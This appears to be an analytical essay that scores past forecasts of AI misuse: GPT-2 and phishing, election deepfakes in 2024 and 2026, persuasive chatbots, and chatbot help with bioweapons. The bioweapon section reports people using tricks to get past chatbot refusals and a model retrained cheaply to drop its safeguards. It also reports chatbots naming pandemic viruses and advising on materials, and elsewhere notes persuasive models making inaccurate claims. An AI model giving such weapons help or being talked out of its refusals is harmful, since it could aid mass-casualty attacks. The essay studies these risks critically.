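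**Spam and phishing.** This is the hardest use to score. Swindlers certainly use chatbots, and OpenAI's 2025 cases include a probable scam from Cambodia, but it is much less clear how many more victims they get that way. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), American workers supplied details about themselves and their jobs, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote each of them a phishing message, and they rated how convincing it was. They knew the messages were fake and written by AI.

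*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) comes closer to measuring uplift. One group of people saw three AI-written emails that drew on a target's public social media posts, and another group saw three real phishing emails from an industry collection. Each group also saw two harmless emails. The comparison can show whether a model writes more plausible phishing emails than criminals do, but not whether more people lose money.

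Scammers now use AI-written messages in actual fraud, but nobody has established the scale of this use. In one scam that OpenAI investigated, targeted advertisements seem to have played a large part in drawing people in. The FBI's loss figures cover all cybercrime, so they don't show how much AI-written messages added to the losses.

In 2019, OpenAI had to look for misuse by reading forums where people might discuss it. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own computers, so the company could observe misuse far better, and it found 30 covert influence operations this way in two and a half years. It would not have seen operators who used an open-weight model or another company's chatbot.

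### Right about the uses, wrong about the model and the date

The narrow claim looks like a false alarm, because GPT-2 did not set off a visible wave of fake news or fraud, either after the Brown students published their copy or after OpenAI released the original. A government may have misused it without being detected, and whether the nine-month delay prevented any harm is a separate question.

The broad claim has held up. By 2026 people were putting language models to all four uses. OpenAI deserves only moderate credit for that, because people were already doing all four without AI, and it was easy to predict that somebody would eventually use a text generator to write spam. Predicting when this would start to matter, and how much, would have been harder and more useful. NewsGuard's first count of AI-written news sites came more than four years after the warning. Looking back on GPT-2,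 Clark, by then at Anthropic, wrote that it is hard to foresee how severe the effects of an imagined risk will be, and that this is a big problem for anyone who uses such risks to justify policy in the present (quoted in Willison, 2024).

Solaiman and colleagues had come closer in November 2019. They noted that GPT-2 still needed a lot of human supervision to produce consistently convincing messages, and reasoned that this gave people an incentive to build an easy-to-use public service for producing text. They wrote that such a service would let unskilled people do harm but that it was hard to predict when one would appear, and OpenAI launched one three years later.

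None of the four uses has caused mass harm. Fraud and junk news cause diffuse harm, and influence operations have mostly failed to find an audience. OpenAI grades these operations on the Brookings Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for activity that stays on one platform and hardly spreads, to 6. None of the first five it exposed scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). In August 2026 it exposed a Russian campaign to promote a self-described "expert community", which Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* put at the lower end of 3. The Iranian journalists scored 4. The operators may be improving, but OpenAI assigns these grades itself and can grade only the operations it catches.

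The operation that OpenAI considers the widest-reaching so far owed little to AI-written propaganda. The Russian operatives behind it used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their bosses. They claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one event took place. After a Polish report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who said they supported Bandera from entering the country.

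## Deepfakes in the 2024 elections: checking a warning by counting cases

A fake video must reach voters to influence them, so election deepfakes are easier to observe than the misuse OpenAI looked for after releasing GPT-2. In 2024, journalists and researchers kept public lists of AI-made election material from around the world. Those lists are the main evidence for judging the warnings that officials and experts gave before voting began.

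### The forecasts and their deadlines

The best-known forecast came out in January 2024, when the World Economic Forum's *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024) ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe threat of the next two years. Almost three billion people were due to vote in countries including India, Britain and the United States, and the Forum warned that false information "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies". The Forum attributed much of the concern to AI, which people could use to flood the world's information systems with false narratives.

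Nobody can check the ranking itself, because no later event can show that one risk deserved first place and another second. The ranking came from a survey in which 1,490 experts assessed how severe each risk was, according to IISD, a research institute that follows international policy. Those assessments don't measure how likely each risk was. The sentence about disrupted elections is more useful because it gives a deadline, January 2026, and a rough scale, "several" countries. But it gives no probability and does not define radical disruption. It also covers false information of every kind, so an election disrupted by rumours that didn't involve AI would count in its favour.

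Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, likened AI fakes to an "atomic bomb" that could change how people vote. That metaphor is hard to check against events, but some of her other remarks were more specific. According to Digital Watch's *EU concerned about deepfakes in elections*, she cautioned that anyone could make a deepfake in 30 minutes and that extensive use of them could undermine fair elections. In an interview carried by European Newsroom, she told journalists that false stories might appear in the last days or even hours before the European Parliament elections of June 2024, perhaps claiming that the new parliament would ban traditional cars or send people to war. She specified a place, a date and a method, but said only that this could happen.

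In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that people raised concerns strikingly similar to those of 2024 before the 2020 US election. Senator Rubio, for example, warned about a fake video. The feared wave of deepfakes did not come.

A scorer can restate the 2024 forecasts in two ways. The strong version is that AI-made fakes would change the winner of a national election, or force the authorities to postpone or annul one, in at least three countries (a guess at what "several" means) by January 2026. The mild version is that AI fakes would become a routine part of political campaigns. A list of cases can show fairly well whether the mild version came true, but it is much weaker evidence about the strong one.

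Before the European vote, the Wilson Center noted that experts disagreed about how much AI disinformation would affect results. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted no misinformation apocalypse, and after the 2024 votes they set out to check that prediction.

### Counting the fakes

Kapoor and Narayanan took all 78 cases that the magazine WIRED had collected from the 2024 elections and sorted them by intent. They coded a case as deceptive if someone had used AI to show a candidate saying something the candidate never said. They coded parody, translation and chatbot mistakes as not deceptive.

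Half of the cases, 39, involved no intent to deceive. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. Venezuelan journalists used AI newsreaders to present stories that might have led the government to retaliate against a real presenter. In 19 of the 22 cases where candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning, they apparently did so to improve their campaign material, not to mislead anyone. Of the 39 deceptive cases, four were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception worldwide.

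For each deceptive case, they then estimated what it would have cost to hire a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor to make the same thing without AI. No estimate was more than a few hundred dollars. One video on the list turned out to use a hired actor and no AI.

These estimates measure uplift for only one fake at a time. A thousand different fakes at $300 each would cost $300,000 by hand and very little with AI. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that the extra fakes compete for the same viewers, so a thousand of them may have no more effect than ten. They were also grading their own prediction, and intent is a matter of judgment. In Indonesia, the campaign of Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, used AI-made cartoons that depicted him as likable. Coders might disagree about whether that was ordinary campaigning or deception.

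Other counts compared AI fakes with cheap fakes. The News Literacy Project, an American educational charity, collected known misinformation about the 2024 US election and found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-made content. One cheap fake slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris to make her sound drunk or ill, and another used actors to accuse her of a hit-and-run. An Indian fact-checker reviewed roughly ten times as many cheap fakes and conventionally edited items as deepfakes. One Indian fake cut the word "not" from a speech by opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. In Bangladesh, the ratio was more than 20 to 1.

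In *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London counted only items that had gone viral. They identified 16 in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections together, and found no evidence that any of them had changed a result. Counting only viral items partly answers the complaint that lists treat a fake seen by ten people like one seen by ten million. Jourová's forecast of last-minute fakes reasonably described how such material might appear, but nothing in the count supports the comparison to an atomic bomb.

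### What the lists leave out

Lists like these include only fakes that somebody noticed, recognised as AI-made and reported. They mostly miss fakes shared in private WhatsApp or Telegram groups, where much political material circulates in countries such as India and Brazil. They also miss fakes convincing enough that nobody suspected them. Software does not reliably detect the fakes that people miss. When the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested popular chatbots in 2026, most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, sometimes even when they had generated the item themselves (Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

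Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that 78 is surprisingly few and might mean that the WIRED list has many gaps. As a check, they compare it with the German Marshall Fund's list, which had 133 entries, though that list began in September 2023. The similar totals are only mildly reassuring, because both lists could be missing the same cases.

A method biologists use to count fish can estimate how many cases both election lists missed. If, hypothetically, 40 cases appeared on both, WIRED's list would include 40 of the German Marshall Fund's 133 cases, or 30%. If WIRED's 78 cases were also 30% of all the cases that exist, the total would be about 78 ÷ 0.30 = 260. That would still be a small number for a year of elections on every continent. But the method assumes that the two lists were compiled independently, and both relied heavily on press reports. Both were therefore likely to include fakes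 that made the news and miss those in private groups, so 260 would be too low by an unknown amount.

Even a complete list of cases would not show how deepfakes affected votes. If one side wins an election with 3 million voters by two points, its margin is 60,000 votes. A fake that moved 30,000 people, or 1% of voters, from the loser to the winner would account for that whole margin. An opinion poll of 1,000 people would not detect the shift, because its margin of error is about three points either way. When researchers report no evidence that deepfakes changed an election, they therefore have good grounds for ruling out a landslide caused by a deepfake, but much weaker grounds for ruling out a one-point shift. Concluding that deepfakes did not change the result usually also depends on the margin of victory, since most national elections are not close enough for one point to matter.

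### New Hampshire, Slovakia and Romania

People often cite three cases as evidence that the warnings were right. Of these, New Hampshire has the strongest link to AI, and Romania had the most disruption.

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, between 5,000 and 25,000 people got a phone call in which an AI clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. The call became one of the most famous deepfakes of the year. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals, admitted ordering it and said he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. A magician told reporters that Kramer had paid him $150 to make the recording. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, and a state jury later acquitted him of voter suppression.

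Biden won the primary by more than 50,000 votes, even though his supporters had to write in his name, so the call did not change the winner. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that it changed much, since it worked only on people who believed the president was phoning to ask them not to vote. They add that a voice impersonator could have recorded the same message. Such a call could matter more in a closer contest: if one in twenty of 25,000 people stayed home, that would be 1,250 votes, and some primaries are decided by fewer.

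Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023, during a legally required pause in campaigning, a recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal pro-EU party, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. Fact-checkers quickly identified signs of AI, but the recording kept spreading, and Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, a former prime minister. An opinion article at Democracy Technologies presents this sequence of events as an illustration of what deepfakes can do to a democracy. However, Fico's party had led most polls that year, and it won by five points, about 148,000 votes. The recording would have decided who came first only if about 74,000 people, or one voter in forty, had switched from Šimečka to Fico because of it.

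The final surveys that put Šimečka ahead are poor evidence that the recording changed the result, though people who blame it sometimes cite them. They include the two main exit polls, which questioned people who had already voted, so anyone the recording had swayed would have reported their changed vote. The exit polls were simply wrong. A better argument for the alarmed side is that Slovakia elects its parliament proportionally, and Fico's coalition took 79 of the 150 seats. It would have lost its majority with four fewer, which would have required a shift of fewer than 74,000 votes. No study has shown that the recording shifted any votes. In any case, the Slovak election took place before the forecasts of January 2024 and helped to inspire them, so it cannot also confirm them.

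In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider who had polled in single digits for most of the campaign, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 23% of the vote. On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election. This was as clear a disruption of a national vote as anyone had forecast, and it happened within the two years covered by the World Economic Forum's warning.

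There is little evidence that AI played a part in the Romanian case. The court referred to the non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence" in the campaign. But the intelligence documents that the Romanian president declassified two days earlier mainly describe other methods: about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became active together shortly before the vote, and roughly $380,000 that one TikTok user paid to influencers. Romanian journalists later reported that a mainstream party had financed one of the influencer campaigns, which ended up promoting Georgescu. TikTok's recommendation system, which is a kind of AI, showed his videos to millions of people. But the 2024 warnings were about generated fakes, and no famous deepfake was involved in this case.

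No one measured how many votes the TikTok campaign had won him, either. The court acted because it thought the process had been unfair, and it did not need to find that the unfairness had changed the result. Romania therefore counts as one of the Forum's "several" countries if all false and manipulative content is included, but not on the strong reading, which requires AI-made fakes.

### Why one more fake changes little

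Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, who study the media and misinformation, argued before the 2024 elections that fears about generative AI were overblown. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), they responded to the common arguments that AI would make false content more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to each reader. After the elections, Simon and Altay returned to the subject in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025).

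They argue that the internet already held more false stories than anyone could read, so quantity was never the problem. Most people see few of these stories because they aren't looking for them, and those who do see them are a small and committed minority. Eady and colleagues (2023) studied Russian propaganda on Twitter during the 2016 US campaign and found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. These users were mainly strong Republicans, who had little room to move further in the direction the propagandists wanted.

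Making fakes more realistic also adds little, because someone who already believes that a politician is corrupt will accept a wrongly captioned photograph, and someone who admires her will reject even a flawless video. Kapoor and Narayanan make the same point about video-game footage, which people have passed off as real with some success. Tailoring messages to individual voters requires reliable data about each voter and a way to reach them, and tailored political messages have usually persuaded people only slightly better than a good message sent to everybody.

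Research from before the AI boom found that votes are hard to change. Kalla and Broockman (2018) pooled 49 field experiments on canvassing, phone calls, post and advertising in American general elections, and their best estimate of the average effect on whom people voted for was zero. Voters in such elections mostly know which party they support and hear from both sides constantly. Since professional campaigns with millions of dollars hardly change their votes, a stranger with a deepfake probably won't either.

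This explanation has limits. Kapoor and Narayanan note that it may fit best in polarised countries where the main parties are equally good at reaching voters. Romania in 2024 was different, because many voters were undecided, the candidate was little known, and his rivals hardly noticed his campaign. Kalla and Broockman also found larger effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot simply follow their party. Sceptics who rely on the average result from American general elections should therefore be less confident about a local referendum.

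### Doubt and the liar's dividend

A deepfake could also do harm without convincing anybody. Once people know that a recording might be fake, a politician can dismiss a damaging but real one as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris at an airport near Detroit was AI-made. The crowd was real and numbered in the thousands. Kapoor and Narayanan are sceptical about deepfakes, but they list the liar's dividend among the real dangers of AI.

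*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians can win back support by falsely dismissing a real scandal as misinformation. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read or watched a report of a real politician's scandal, and some then saw the politician's denial. The denial won back some support after a written report but not after a video. The experiments took place before realistic AI video became common, so the video result may be out of date. Americans who have since seen many convincing fakes could well be more willing to believe that a video is fake.

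Counting deepfakes would not measure this harm, because it comes from false claims that authentic recordings are fake. It could occur even in a country with no political deepfakes.

A general loss of trust is harder to establish. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 people in Britain different versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. It left more of them uncertain than deceived, and the uncertain ones trusted news on social media less. In a March 2026 Marist poll, 85% of Americans thought AI-made political content would spread misinformation about that year's midterm elections (FiftyPlusOne, *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 2026). But the poll measured expectations, which may have come from the warnings.

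There is evidence that warnings about deepfakes cause some of the loss of trust they predict. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) warned some people about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warned group became more likely to disbelieve real videos and no better at spotting fakes. Lower trust therefore may not confirm the 2024 forecasts, since a false alarm that frightened enough people could also cause it.

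### Chatbots that argue back

The research behind the sceptical case concerns messages that people receive passively, such as a leaflet or a video, but a chatbot can ask voters what they care about and answer their objections. In December 2025 two large sets of experiments suggested that this interaction makes a difference.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, reports experiments in three countries. About two months before the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans discussed the candidates with a chatbot instructed to argue for either Harris or Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a scale from 0 to 100. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The larger effect is about four times what researchers had measured for video advertisements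 in the two previous presidential elections. In Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118), the chatbots moved opposition voters by around ten points. The chatbots persuaded people largely by offering facts and evidence, some of it wrong, and became much less persuasive when the researchers barred them from using facts and evidence.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in Science by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports a larger study. Almost 77,000 people in Britain talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. When the researchers combined every method that had made a model more persuasive, a conversation moved people's agreement with a statement by an average of 15.9 points out of 100, and by 26.1 points among those who had disagreed at the start. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and around 30% of their claims were inaccurate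 when the methods were combined. More than a third of the effect remained a month later.

These are large effects for political persuasion, but the participants were paid to take part in the conversation. Outside an experiment, a campaign first has to get people to talk to its chatbot, and the other side's supporters have the least reason to do so. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran two survey experiments with 10,417 people and included this step in their estimates. They estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with about $100 with ordinary campaign methods, but concluded that ordinary methods were still much easier to use on a large scale.

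Few Americans consulted chatbots about the next election either. In a Pew survey cited in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), only 8% of adults said they had asked one for information about the 2026 midterms. People who ask chatbots about politics want facts, such as the date of the election, much more often than advice on whom to vote for. If all of that 8% had instead talked to a chatbot as partisan and effective as the pro-Harris one, the average voter would have moved by 0.08 × 3.9, or about 0.3 points on the 100-point scale. The worry for later elections is that the 8% could grow quickly. If half the country already consulted one company's chatbot, that company would not need to draw people into a conversation.

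### The 2026 midterms as a harder test

One could object that 2024 was too easy a test. The American Prospect (2026) recalled that fakes still had telltale signs then, such as hands with too many fingers, and that campaign staff feared voters would punish them for using AI. If that is why little happened, 2024 was a poor guide to what would follow.

By 2026 AI video looked far better, and American campaigns were much less reluctant to use it. In Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Republicans said AI advertisements were cheaper and easier to make than traditional ones. Four weeks before the vote, The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalled that 2024 was supposed to have been the first AI election, and renewed the warning for 2026.

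The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, kept a running count of ads made at least partly with AI:

| Count published or running to | Ads found | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| 11 October 2026 | 220 | More than $137 million |

In the 2024 campaigns the same group had detected less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads. A count made after the 2026 election put that year's total at $187 million, over 3,000 times the 2024 figure, with 90% of the ads coming from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). On the mild reading, the forecasters of January 2024 were right in substance but about two years early. AI is now an ordinary tool of American campaigning,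 but AI ads made up less than 3% of advertising spending for the 2026 elections, which had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026).

The dollar figures are what sponsors paid to run ads containing AI-made material, whether or not the ads were deceptive. They cover both an ad that uses an AI-made handshake in place of stock footage and an ad that makes an opponent appear to say things they never said. They don't measure how many people watched or believed the ads.

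In the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), 69% of the ads, with 78% of the spending, carried no AI disclaimer, and by October that share of ads had passed 70%. No federal rule requires a disclaimer, though at least 29 states restrict AI in campaign ads in some way. The true share of ads without a disclaimer is probably higher. The researchers found their cases by following news reports, watching for suspicious images and searching for AI disclaimers, which finds only ads that disclose. The group calls its totals an undercount because they leave out undisclosed ads whose AI nobody noticed.

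The Texas Senate race came closest to what people had feared. An ad by the Republican candidate, Ken Paxton, showed an AI-made version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue about God and gender that Talarico never gave (Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). The group Citizens for Sanity posted six more AI-made pieces mocking him. PolitiFact described one in which a lifelike Talarico calls Jesus "a radical feminist" while a woman hurries her children past him.

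Talarico won, although only about a third of the advertising money spent on the race in late October favoured the Democrats. Three weeks after the election, NPR published its assessment, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). Republican strategists, whose party had suffered heavy losses, said campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

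Those losses show that AI ads could not prevent a party from losing in a bad year, but not whether the ads had any effect, because nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without them. Talarico might have won by more without the ads, or the ads might have annoyed people and helped him, as some operatives had told Axios could happen. Measuring the effect would take an experiment in which some randomly chosen voters saw the ads and others did not.

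Experimental evidence on the persuasiveness of AI-made media is mixed. Before the vote, researchers at Utah Valley University reported that deepfakes swayed opinion as effectively as real recordings and scored as high or higher for credibility (KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*). *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that consumers in another study were more likely to prefer human-made ads to AI ones, although people can dislike an ad and still be influenced by it. The Utah result implies that deepfakes would help a campaign only modestly if it already has damaging real footage of its opponent, and more if it has none.

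Travis Ridout, one of the Wesleyan group's directors, worries that some voters will recognise an ad as AI-generated and still absorb its false message, and that others will decide to believe nothing. He may be right, and the harm would be diffuse and slow to appear. It would also differ from the disruption forecast in 2024, when people feared anonymous fakes released in the last hours before a vote, too late for anyone to answer. In Texas the best-known fake came from a candidate's campaign, and its target had time to respond in a video that his opponents were "lying about a candidate in this race".

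## Chatbots and biological weapons: what was warned, and for when

Warnings about chatbots and biological weapons concern a much larger and much rarer harm than warnings about election deepfakes. Nobody can score them by counting cases, because so few exist. The best-known warnings date from 2023, in the months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Scoring them requires separating claims about that year's chatbots from claims about later ones.

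### Two exercises and a Senate hearing

In June 2023, Soice, Rocha and colleagues described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* Three groups of three or four people without scientific training had an hour to find out whether chatbots would help them cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses, pointed to published laboratory methods and gave advice on getting materials. Two groups sometimes had to use tricks to get past refusals, and the third met none. The chatbots also overlooked a requirement that makes one of the four viruses harder to produce. The findings are based on what the groups reported at the end of the hour, and Soice and colleagues acknowledged that the exercise was "not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments".

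That October, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) reported a larger exercise. Seventeen people, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, posed as bioterrorists who openly admitted their plans and questioned two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. One version had its original safeguards. Other developers had spent about $200 retraining the second to answer anything, whereas the model's original training had cost millions. The target was the virus behind the 1918 flu pandemic, which the researchers chose partly because they thought it would have a 95% chance of failing to spread today.

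The original version almost always refused, and the retrained one almost always tried to help. No participant gathered all the necessary information within one to three hours, though one came very close. The models' invented facts and references wasted much of the participants' time. In the researchers' own tests, the retrained model could describe a complete route in 30 minutes to a user who could recognise and ignore its mistakes, which beginners often can't do.

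Anthropic's chief executive testified to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) drew on six months of research that Anthropic had done with biosecurity experts. Amodei wrote that some steps in using biology to cause harm require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, and that existing AI systems could fill in some of those steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He classed the greater danger as a medium-term risk, meaning one "we will face in two to three years". He wrote that extrapolating from existing systems to those expected in that period suggested "a substantial risk" that AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" if appropriate safeguards were not in place.

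| Warning | About models then in use | About later models | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues | "Cannot yet" guide non-experts to reliably cause a pandemic, but can help them identify and seek known dangerous viruses | Will make pandemic viruses widely accessible once scientists credibly identify them | None |
| Gopal and colleagues | Have "arguably" not reached the point where unrestricted access does more harm than good | Will reach it, and publishing their weights will defeat any safeguard | None |
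| Amodei | Fill in some of the difficult steps, unreliably | Substantial risk of filling in all of them, without safeguards | July 2025 to July 2026 |

None of the three claimed that a chatbot of 2023 would let a beginner cause a pandemic. Soice and colleagues were more alarmed than their "cannot yet" suggests. They attributed the chatbots' inability to enable a pandemic mainly to how little the public knows about which viruses would spread, rather than to the chatbots themselves. Their forecast therefore depends on progress in virology as much as on progress in AI. They also thought that even a poor candidate virus was dangerous. They estimated that releasing one with only a 5% chance of starting a pandemic, at a tenth of the historical fatality rate, would kill a million people on average, which implies about 20 million deaths if a pandemic did start.

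The two MIT papers are not independent, because the biologist Kevin Esvelt helped conceive both. He also helped prepare a demonstration that same year, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). Esvelt asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death, and put the unassembled components in test tubes. A colleague then carried them in a box into a White House meeting. Officials may well have remembered the demonstration, but it could not show that a beginner would have got as far, because Esvelt is a specialist.

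Amodei's forecast became firmer as other people repeated it. His spoken version, as quoted in Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, has no condition about safeguards. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said a number of the witnesses had put the worst biological dangers two years away and that it might be less. Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported that Amodei feared bioweapons "in as little as two years". The written testimony described a risk that AI would have a certain ability at some time between July 2025 and July 2026 if developers took no precautions. From the newspaper reports, a reader might instead have expected an attack in July 2025.

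### The missing comparison

Neither MIT study had a group that used only the internet, so neither could show uplift. Gopal and colleagues compared a model with safeguards to one without, which measures how much the safeguards withhold rather than how much a chatbot adds to a search engine. In the classroom exercise, people could use search engines alongside the chatbots, so the effects of the two are even harder to separate. In June 2023, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* called it "an open question" whether the language models of the time taught such subjects better than search engines did.

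Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection. They argued that a chatbot lets people judge quickly whether an idea is feasible, and that "ease and apparent feasibility" affect what people do. They did not claim that chatbots were the only source of the information. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* adds that a chatbot can bring up things the user did not know to ask about. It gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried to make biological weapons and failed. One hypothesis is that the cult's lead scientist, who had a doctorate in virology, did not appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. He could have learned this using a search engine, but only if he had thought to look it up.

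These are good reasons to expect some uplift, but they are not measurements of it. If ease changes behaviour, an experiment should be able to detect the change, but neither study was designed to. Amodei had a better answer, because he was talking about knowledge that was not on Google, and a chatbot that supplied it correctly would add something almost by definition. But he described the research only "at a very coarse level" and offered senators the details in private, so the public could not check it.

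Anthropic later endorsed the principle behind the objection. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) said that testers need to compare AI with the most easily accessible alternative, the internet. By then Anthropic had run its own trials with internet-only groups.

### What the companies could not rule out

In May 2025, 22 months after the testimony, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models. Its policy requires these protections for a model that could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company "could not rule out the need" for the protections and was applying them as a precaution. In its announcement, Anthropic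 said it had "not yet determined" whether the model required them and might remove them if it did not.

The protections included separate AI models to read users' questions and the chatbot's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic paid outsiders to report ways around these filters. It also limited how fast data could leave its computers, because a model's weights are a very large file that a thief would need time to copy.

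OpenAI took a similar step two months later, when it released ChatGPT agent in July. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (OpenAI, 2025), published in June, had forecast that the company's coming models would reach the level it calls High, at which a model could give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code by itself, as High, although it wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice to cause severe biological harm. A staff member quoted by Fortune (2025) said the company couldn't "say for sure" that it could, but that a release without thorough safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI then used almost the same wording for GPT-5.

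"Cannot rule out" is a much weaker claim than "will enable". Suppose a company adds safeguards unless it is at least 95% sure that a model gives no serious help. It would make the same announcement whether it put the chance of serious help at 6% or at 90%. The announcement may also reflect the limits of the tests. If a model passes all of the company's tests, the company can no longer use them to rule out serious help, even if real attackers would gain little. OpenAI conceded that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, and Anthropic wrote that a model's status takes longer to determine as the model nears the threshold.

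Anthropic had been confident that its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell well short of the threshold, but Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on tasks that stand in for weapons work. Some outside testers told the company that Opus 4 performed unlike any model they had tested. OpenAI's decision, which came within days of the second anniversary of Amodei's forecast, is the more independent support for it, since Amodei runs Anthropic.

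This does not confirm the forecast, because a model can significantly assist someone without filling in "all the missing pieces". Outsiders also cannot check which pieces are still missing, because Anthropic withholds the details of the attacks it worries about to avoid encouraging them. The forecast also assumed that developers would not add appropriate safeguards. Both companies did add them, although anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. By July 2026, when Amodei's three years ran out, the available evidence was consistent with the direction and rough timing of his forecast but was not enough to show whether AI had reached the ability he described.

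The companies' later statements vary in tone. In September 2025 Anthropic called biological misuse a "low-probability/high-impact" scenario and said its staff disagreed about the size of the risk. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that biology was "by far the area I'm most worried about", The Star reported. OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. But in 2026 OpenAI treated newer models, including GPT-5.5, as High.

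### What experts thought the risk was

The 2023 warnings did not include probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked for them in its 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. The main question was how likely people were to cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028.

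Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these median answers from the experts:

| Condition | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies make safeguards harder to bypass and the law requires DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

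A yearly risk of 0.3% means one such epidemic every 333 years on average, and 1.5% means one every 67 years. The generalists gave similar answers.

In the second and third rows, the median risk is slightly lower if half of all non-experts can make a live virus than if a model does well on a written test, though the virus scenario sounds much more dangerous. The difference may be noise, since each figure comes from a few dozen people guessing about something with almost no precedent. This is a reason to trust only the rough size of these numbers.

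Most of the panel did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model already did. The institute and SecureBio ran the comparison together. SecureBio had designed the test, and Esvelt and several of his co-authors belonged to it.

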